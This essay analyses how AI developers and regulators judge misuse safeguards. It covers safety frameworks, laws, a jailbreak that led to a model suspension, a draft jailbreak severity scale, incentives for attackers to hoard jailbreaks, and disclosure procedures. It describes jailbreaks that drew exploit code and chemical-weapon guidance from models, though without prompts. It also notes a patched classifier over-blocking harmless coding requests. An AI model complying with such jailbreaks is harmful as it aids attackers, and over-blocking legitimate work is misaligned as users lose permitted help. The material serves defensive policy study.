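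Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, staff prepare a safety case before an external launch to show that they have reduced the risks "to manageable levels". The company gives no number for "manageable" either. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This warning is vaguer than OpenAI's clause and has fewer conditions.

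### Rules with legal force

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. They can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter dates from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

Of all these rules, the Code comes closest to requiring an acceptance criterion. For each of the main risks, a company has to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It then has to add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that people will get around the safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it chooses the acceptable level and the size of the margin itself. The tiers mainly describe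 what the model can do. The Code's standard for the safeguards themselves is that they be "sufficiently robust" under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking.

A safety margin can reverse a release decision. Suppose the example assistant's developer simulates 300 serious attempts and 4 of them defeat the safeguard. The measured rate of 1.3% is within the 2% limit, but the upper 95% confidence bound is about 3%. The developer would release the assistant if it compared only the measured rate with the limit, but not if it used the upper bound as its safety margin.

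California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and decides whether they are adequate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The example assistant's attacks, with 100 deaths each, would qualify, but the law sets no limit on how likely such an attack may be.

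California also lets a company change its framework, even to lower a standard. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to lower a standard quietly.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts have long experience of deciding what is unreasonable, and this wording would have let them judge the safeguard itself instead of whether the developer followed its own plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced the prohibition with duties to publish and report, modelled largely on California's. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

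In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Voluntary federal rules

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites a December 2025 order against what it calls an inconsistent and costly compliance regime created by differing state laws. The administration's own rules are voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" 30 days before their planned release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*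 quotes a clause that rules out any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the arrangement continues the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration secured in 2023, but now centres on cybersecurity and national security.

This framework may contain numbers, but the public cannot see them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, and the benchmarking process may be classified, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train its model on them, but the reason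 for keeping the passing level secret is less clear.

The government still has power over releases, despite the word "voluntary." The Center for American Progress points out that in June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, offers guidance on misuse in AI 800-1. Its second public draft, from January 2025, advises developers to match their safeguards to the risk of misuse before deploying a model. The guidance is voluntary and lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

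On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

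The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold the board committee's compliance review by the same day. A company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

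### Who judges, and what follows from failure

| Rule | Main evidence | Who judges | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A Risk Report every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | It reports deviations from its stated practices |
| OpenAI's framework | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | It does not deploy the model |
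| Google DeepMind's framework | A safety case | A corporate governance body | It does not release the model generally |
| EU Code | State-of-the-art tests, usually with outside evaluators | The company, then the EU's AI Office | It does not proceed; under the AI Act, fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The published framework and a report on each new model | The state attorney general | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
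| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | State authorities | Fines up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| June 2026 executive order | Government tests, if the developer agrees to them | Federal agencies | No penalty in the order |
| White House accord | An outside audit | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |

The EU's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. For a large company, they matter more than California's fines, because the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a smaller share for a larger company.

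When a Risk Report relies heavily on comparison with other developers' models, Anthropic requires extra approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. This is a sensible safeguard, because pointing to competitors is an easy way to excuse a release. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't assess its conclusions, or when the trust asks for one. A third party also checks the company's procedures about once a year, but Anthropic limits that check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

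California's attorney general is in a similar position. The state can punish a developer for departing from its own framework, but if that framework is weak, the law sets no minimum level of robustness for the state to enforce.

### One safeguard under five kinds of standard

The kind of standard matters most when the whole industry is too lax. Suppose that rivals' safeguards usually fail in 10% of serious attempts, while the example assistant's safeguard uses the best methods anyone has deployed and fails in 8% (both figures are invented). Without a safeguard, the assistant would add 9.8 deaths a year. The safeguard reduces that to about 0.8, which is better than the industry norm of about 1 but four times the budget of 0.2.

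| Kind of standard | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | The developer's own risk budget; none of the published rules | Fails, because 8% is above 2% |
| State of the art | The EU Code, chiefly for testing methods | Passes, because nobody does better |
| Reasonable care | Negligence law; the RAISE Act as first passed | Depends on the cost of improvement |
| Comparison with other models | OpenAI's adjustment clause; Anthropic's added-risk argument | Probably passes, because rivals are worse |
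| Duty to follow one's own plan | SB 53; the amended RAISE Act | Depends on what the developer wrote |

The outcome under the EU Code as a whole is less certain than the table suggests. The developer would have to justify treating 0.8 deaths a year as acceptable, and the AI Office could reject its reasoning, though the office would have no published figure to cite.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Most tugs at the time had no such equipment, but Judge Learned Hand held that an industry's custom did not settle what was reasonable, because an entire industry may lag behind. By that reasoning, an AI developer could not defend a weak safeguard merely by showing that its rivals' were weaker.

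Hand later gave a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the loss. Cutting the assistant's failure rate from 8% to 2% would prevent about 0.59 deaths a year. At HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million per death prevented, that is worth £590,000 a year. If the improvement costs £300,000 a year, the developer is negligent without it. If it costs £5 million, the developer may release the assistant as it is, although it exceeds the risk budget.

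Withholding the assistant altogether would prevent 0.8 deaths a year, a benefit worth about £800,000. A popular product benefits its users far more than that, so the formula would favour release. Someone who still thinks the assistant is too dangerous must either place a higher value on preventing these deaths, as HSE allows where people are especially averse to a risk, or reject the idea that benefits to customers can justify deaths among strangers. A fixed budget is based on the second view. It is a stricter standard than reasonable care, and a developer that adopts it should be able to explain why.

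German nuclear law goes further than "state of the art". In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished what engineers can currently build from what current science considers necessary. The licensing statute required the precautions that science considered necessary, and if nobody could yet build them, the authorities had to refuse the licence. Under this approach, the developer of the example assistant would have to wait if even the best safeguard in the industry fell short of what current science considers necessary. A state-of-the-art standard makes developers keep up with progress, but it cannot make them wait for a safeguard that nobody can yet build.

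Because developers must follow their own plans, a developer that had published its 2% limit and then released the assistant at 8% could face a fine in California. If it had promised only "significant obstacles" to misuse, the same release would probably comply. A legal department that notices this will advise against publishing numbers. Anthropic's policy also allows some flexibility, since the company promises either to follow the practices in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them.

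### Numbers or judgement

Anthropic's early experience supports relying on judgement rather than fixed rules. The first version of its policy set several fixed figures, and after a year the company found that it had missed some of them. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline because the extra time gave better results. The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer between current models and dangerous ones, but Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with existing methods. The 2024 revision doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that they might miss new risks and that its most accurate tests changed too often.

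OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also acknowledges that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls them an "aspirational north star". Putting a number in a law would have a further disadvantage, because legislatures are slow to change figures that turn out to be wrong.

A company can also choose to be stricter than any written rule requires. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was voluntary, so Anthropic can end it when it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing,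 and evaluators embedded in the companies.

The absence of numbers causes the most trouble in auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could thus meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits, and has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but the objection is sound. The standard itself is also undefined. Even a perfectly independent auditor can't say whether a safeguard "sufficiently" reduces risk without deciding what is sufficient, which is the decision the audit was supposed to check.

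A target can be checked even if it doesn't measure risk. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined, with a deadline of January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounties on its biological classifiers. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had specified the comparison and the deadline in advance. An outsider with both sets of findings could repeat the check.

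The argument for relying on judgement is strongest when choosing tests and weakest when setting the level of acceptable harm. New attacks make old tests obsolete, but they don't change how many deaths a year a society is willing to accept. A law could therefore require developers to publish a limit on expected harm and the uncertainty in their estimates, while leaving the tests to experts. It could also require any developer that releases a model above its limit to publicly give its reasons and get approval from someone outside the company. That would remove the advantage of writing a vague plan, though regulators would still have to stop developers from setting the limit absurdly high.

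## Deciding what to do when a jailbreak is found

A developer accepts a safeguard on the evidence available at launch, and a single new jailbreak can overturn that evidence. Acceptance criteria therefore need a rule for who checks later findings, how quickly, and which ones require withdrawing the model from the market. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had not agreed on such a rule. After researchers got around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the model was unavailable worldwide for almost three weeks.

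### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

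Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of Friday, June 12, it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

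*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the negotiations had yielded "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

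The classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive.

The patch probably reduced the real danger by much less than 99%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt and doesn't change the model's capabilities. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a blocked user may get much the same help from it.

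Anthropic is the source for much of this story, including the contents of the Amazon report, the 99% figure and the claim that weaker models could do the same. It is also the source for the claim that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account also changed. Its first public assessment, on the day of the order, described the finding as a few known, minor vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code, the most serious part of the finding, which appeared in the account of June 30. The company may not have known about the code on the first day.

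### Two standards in conflict

Officials told WIRED that the guardrails must not be circumventable. Taken literally, that standard would rule out every model on sale, since no known safeguard is perfect. Anthropic made the same objection, arguing that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is correct about any rule that treats every bypass as disqualifying.

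Outside experts mostly questioned the ban rather than the concern behind it. Infosecurity Magazine reported on June 15 that cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift it. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI call the finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", but add that limited jailbreaks can still be dangerous in high-risk fields.

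The government had better reasons for the suspension than its stated standard suggests. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only the safeguards kept that ability from the public, and researchers got around them within three days of launch. On June 12, nobody could be sure that a broader jailbreak would not soon follow. The government could lift a suspension later, but nobody could take back vulnerabilities that attackers had already collected.

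These reasons justify a short pause while experts examine the finding, but they are a weaker defence of the order the government issued. Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted customers already had fewer safeguards and gained nothing from a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

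Anthropic's standard has problems too. To judge whether a finding is minor, outsiders need to know what the safeguard was supposed to stop. Anthropic published a detailed list only after Fable 5 returned:

| Kind of request | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of them |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block them until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
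| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow them |

The vulnerabilities in the Amazon report belong in the third row if other models could find them. Anthropic described the whole episode as a bypass that reached only into the safety margin. But exploit development is in the second row of the list, and Anthropic says separately that it blocks automatic exploit generation. On that reading, the exploit code was a real failure of the safeguard, though perhaps a harmless one. If the list had been public on June 9, both sides could have argued about which row applied instead of whether any bypass was acceptable.

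### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic published the list together with a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The CJS levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

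Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
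| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Two of these axes concern different kinds of expertise. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, and is high if even expert hackers benefit. Ease of weaponization concerns how much skill with language models an attacker needs. A jailbreak might help an expert hacker enormously but work only for someone who has spent months learning to handle the model.

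The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, which the rater can raise but not lower. The rater might raise it, for example, because the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, because no patch is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse in combination with another open finding. If the capability gain score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when supposedly no other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as severe. The same output today would represent no capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw. IT Brief adds that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task.

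### Weaknesses of the scale

Adding the scores makes some sense because expected harm is roughly the product of the number of people who obtain the jailbreak, the share who can use it, the number of tasks it helps with, and the damage per task. If each point on every axis multiplies harm by the same amount, adding points is equivalent to multiplying those factors. But nobody has shown that a point of discoverability is worth as much as a point of capability gain.

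Adding up the scores can hide the worst feature of a jailbreak. Suppose, for simplicity, that every axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that finds one unknown flaw in power grid software, and that only one expert can operate, might score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. A trick posted online that helps beginners with many routine tasks might score 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12. Most people would want the developer to deal with the power grid jailbreak first. The draft allows the rater to correct this by raising the level, but doesn't require it. A stricter rule would assign a level of at least 3 to any jailbreak with the top score for capability gain.

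A jailbreak gets a lower discoverability score when a researcher reports it confidentially. This is reasonable for judging urgency, but a low score doesn't show that nobody else has found the same technique.

The rater will often be the developer, which has reasons to choose a low number. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. Gleave's organisation tests models for many leading developers, but according to the article, the companies still dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. The ban on lowering a score gives little protection because the developer chooses the inputs.

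The Amazon finding shows how much a rating can depend on the estimate of capability gain. If weaker models really could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero and the scale would have rated the finding level 0, or informational. Anthropic drafted the scale after that same finding took its product, Fable 5, offline. The rating may well be right, but it would be more convincing if CAISI or another outsider had run the comparison with weaker models and published it.

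The scale's baseline drifts, as it does in other comparisons with rivals' models. Capability gain falls whenever another company releases a comparable model with weak safeguards. A developer's own releases can have the same effect. Anthropic named eight models that could write the same exploit code as Fable 5, and five of them were its own.

Today's tools are still the right comparison for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because patching a jailbreak achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But a limit on total harm needs a fixed baseline, so a developer could record a second score against the tools that existed when the model was launched.

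The idea has spread since the summer. In November, Ferreira reported three criteria for the Frontier Model Forum's rating system, and they resemble the first three CJS axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS draft, but they want other developers to join and also want scales for biology and other catastrophic risks.

### Why silence proves little

Waiting for monitoring to detect actual misuse is risky, because attackers who have a good jailbreak may be saving it. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model of the choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it. A saved jailbreak may stop working at any time, because the developer improves its classifiers or someone else reports the technique. But models are also becoming more capable, so a jailbreak that still works later will be worth more.

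Let *h* be the half-life of the jailbreak in months and *τ* the time in which model capability doubles. The model assumes that each doubling adds one unit to the jailbreak's original value of 1. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay,

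Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ,

or no delay if the result is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months as the doubling time, from METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. With a half-life of one year, the attacker should wait about 13 months, which nearly doubles the jailbreak's expected value. With a half-life of three months or less, there is practically nothing to gain by waiting.

This is a toy model without data on real attackers. Some attackers will not wait, because they want money now or don't expect the technique to be useful later. The value of misuse may also level off, or grow faster than the model assumes. Still, the essay's comparison with stockpiled software exploits is plausible, because one study it cites found that such flaws survive for a median of about five years before someone discloses them. The model also suggests that fast patching can remove the incentive to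 hoard. If jailbreaks usually stop working within three months, attackers have to use them soon, while the developer is watching, rather than save them.

A month without any sign of misuse can be weak evidence that nobody holds a universal jailbreak. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody holds one for its model, and an 80% chance that a holder would stay inactive or escape notice for a month (both figures are invented). After a quiet month, the chance that somebody holds one is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%. More quiet months lower it less than one might expect, because someone who is waiting for a better model will probably keep waiting.

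FAR.AI's tests after Fable 5's return are better evidence because the testers were trying to jailbreak the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that they found no universal jailbreak. But they used a fixed set of techniques and looked for universal jailbreaks, whereas Amazon had found a narrow one.

### Getting people to report jailbreaks

Since a developer cannot count on catching attackers, it depends on honest people to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current arrangements discourage them. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report one involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers must apply to the company's bounty programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's agreement covers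 even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Other companies offer less. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which give no way to describe a technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reason, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

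Fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence. If a company records a report, victims could later use that record to show that the company knew of the danger. An acceptance rule that counts only confirmed jailbreaks makes this worse, because a developer can pass by not confirming any. Developers would have less reason to ignore reports if they had to publish how many they received and how long each took to resolve.

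By contrast, Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, lets anyone submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme does not pay, although Anthropic has warned that people may sell jailbreaks on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure after the suspension, since Anthropic's channel for biological and chemical weapons remains closed.

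Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to run a year-round public reporting channel, publish its criteria for severity, and let an independent expert hear appeals. Agreements with researchers should still keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to warn governments and other companies at any time. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert all affected developers at once, and publish how long each developer takes to fix problems.

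The model for handling jailbreak reports is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It tells the affected companies, gives them time to prepare a fix and then publishes an advisory. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that process. The Frontier Model Forum's members also have their own channel. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, they agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to disclose how much they use this channel.

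A software patch usually removes a flaw, but a classifier trained against a jailbreak may miss a reworded version. The same technique may also work on downloadable models that nobody can patch. Publishing a full jailbreak after 90 days, as software researchers often do with a flaw, could therefore help attackers long after the original developer has dealt with it. It is easier to justify keeping the prompt secret than hiding that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was and how long it worked.

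### A response procedure

A developer can settle most of its response before launch. The following steps combine Anthropic's commitments and the disclosure proposals with the lessons of June:

1. Accept reports from anyone, at any time of year, and have a person answer within a fixed period. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.
2. Reproduce the jailbreak on the system that customers use, with every safeguard switched on. Then vary the technique and try it on other harmful requests, because a report shows only the least that a jailbreak can do.
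3. Score its severity, with someone outside the product team making the decision. Until tests show otherwise, the scorer should assume the higher end of each plausible range.
4. Restrict the exposed capability while work on a patch continues. The developer could lower the classifier's cut-off, switch off a feature or limit it to verified customers.
5. Build the patch, and look for other weaknesses of the same kind.
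6. Retest with the reported technique, with variations that the patch's builders have not seen, and with ordinary requests. A 99% block rate on one known technique still leaves room for a patient attacker who keeps trying, and says nothing about new wordings.
7. Notify the person who reported the jailbreak, the government, and other developers whose models may share the weakness. Customers and the public should hear about it once that no longer helps attackers. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing, but has given no deadline.

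The fourth step should begin as soon as a broad jailbreak is reproduced, without waiting for damage, because the developer then knows the safeguard has failed. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, but its example is one that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks.

The risk budget determines how fast these steps have to be. Without safeguards, the example assistant adds 9.8 expected deaths a year, or about 0.027 a day. A universal jailbreak available to every attacker would therefore use up the annual budget of 0.2 deaths in about seven and a half days. Suppose a jailbreak leaks, a patch takes five days to build after the developer hears of it, and an interim restriction would stop 90% of the misuse (again, invented figures).

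| When the developer finds out | Expected deaths if it only builds the patch | If it also restricts at once | If it withdraws the assistant at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 days | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| After 2 days | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

A developer that learns of the jailbreak after ten days has exceeded the budget even if it withdraws the assistant immediately. A report from an outside researcher on the second day therefore saves more expected lives than anything the developer can do on the tenth. The table also shows that a good restriction is nearly as effective as withdrawal and takes much less away from honest users.

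The calculation assumes that each day of access adds the same amount of harm, so it may understate the danger from attacks that need only one evening of help.

### When to withdraw a model

Withdrawal makes sense when no narrower restriction works in time. The developer of the example assistant could commit to withdrawing it if a reproduced universal jailbreak would stay usable for longer than the year's remaining budget allows. If other failures had already used half of the year's budget, that limit would be less than four days.

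A single narrow jailbreak should also trigger withdrawal if its output would be enough for a catastrophe and the developer can't block it. The CJS draft includes this possibility in its reasons for raising a score. Repeated failures of the patch are another important trigger. If people keep finding reworded versions of the same jailbreak, the measurements the developer used to justify acceptance are wrong, and the developer should stop relying on them until it completes a new round of testing.

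A developer also has to be able to carry out the restriction it plans. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so the restriction covered everyone. Regular drills would reveal such problems in advance. A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so it has to decide before release whether to restrict access.

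The conditions for return need to be as precise as the triggers. They could require, for example, that an independent team spend a fixed number of hours on the patched system without finding a jailbreak at or above a stated severity, and that the rate of wrongly blocked requests stay below a stated limit. Without the second condition, a developer under pressure can win approval by blocking far too many requests.

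The government could publish its own triggers but has not yet done so. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the government finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The public cannot see that framework, so a hospital or bank that builds on one of these models has no public rule for judging whether the next narrow jailbreak will lead to a patch or another overnight shutdown.

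## Claiming no more than the evidence shows

Hospitals and banks that cannot see the government's tests have to judge a model largely by what its developer says about the safeguards. Calling a safeguard "robust" gives them little information, because a safeguard that resists one kind of attack may fail against another. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) therefore argues that developers have to state a robustness requirement as a specific claim before anyone can evaluate the evidence for it.

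### The parts of a claim

An outsider needs eleven pieces of information to check a claim about a safeguard. The entries for the example assistant and all its test results below are invented.

| Part | For the example assistant (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguard version | Version 2.1, with every safeguard switched on |
| Date | Tests ended on March 1; the claim expires on September 1 |
| Harm area | Chemical weapons only |
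| Attacker's skill and access | No weapons training; ordinary paid accounts |
| Effort | 145 testers working separately, 100 hours each |
| Definition of success | Full answers to at least 20 of 25 set questions |
| Result and interval | No tester succeeded; the true rate is at most about 2%, with 95% confidence |
| Exclusions | Prompt injection, theft of the model, customers with exemptions |
| Who tested | An outside company that may publish its findings |
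| Who paid | The developer: an hourly wage, plus a bonus for each success |
| What would withdraw the claim | A reproduced jailbreak that meets the definition and stays usable for a week |

A developer can omit details such as the model version without saying anything false, but the version matters because a product may contain several models. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of jailbroken answers from Claude Fable 5 and decided that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. The company said the rest contained only general information that was already public. A claim about Fable 5's safeguards should therefore specify whether an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, its fallback model, counts as a failure.

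Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 handles versions well. It describes the cyber safeguards as matching Fable 5's "with one change" and names the change, so a reader can work out which earlier test results still apply.

### Why the threshold comes first

A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can make a weak safeguard more likely to pass. Suppose the safeguard has a 20% chance of passing under each of five definitions of a universal jailbreak, and the developer can pick any of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it passes under at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

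Anthropic defined universal jailbreaks in two ways on the day it launched Fable 5. In the system card, it describes them as jailbreaks that unblock "most or all cyber tasks". In the launch post, it uses an arguably stricter definition, under which the jailbreak lets a user interact with a model "as if its safeguards were not present".

A developer can also calculate in advance what a test could show. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a result is if the system is acceptable with how likely it is if the system is bad. If an acceptable safeguard fails at rate *a* and a bad one at rate *b*, then *n* independent tests without a failure multiply the odds that the safeguard is bad by

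[(1 − b) / (1 − a)]^n.

For the example assistant, let *a* be 2% of serious attempts and *b* be 4%. Twenty simulated attempts without a failure multiply the odds that the safeguard is bad by 0.66, which lowers an even chance only to 40%. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 112 attempts without a failure. A developer that can run only 20 knows before it starts that even a perfect result will not support a strong claim.

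Kaur compares this with drug trials. After disasters such as thalidomide, medicine came to require trials large enough to detect the harm in question, with the analysis registered in advance.

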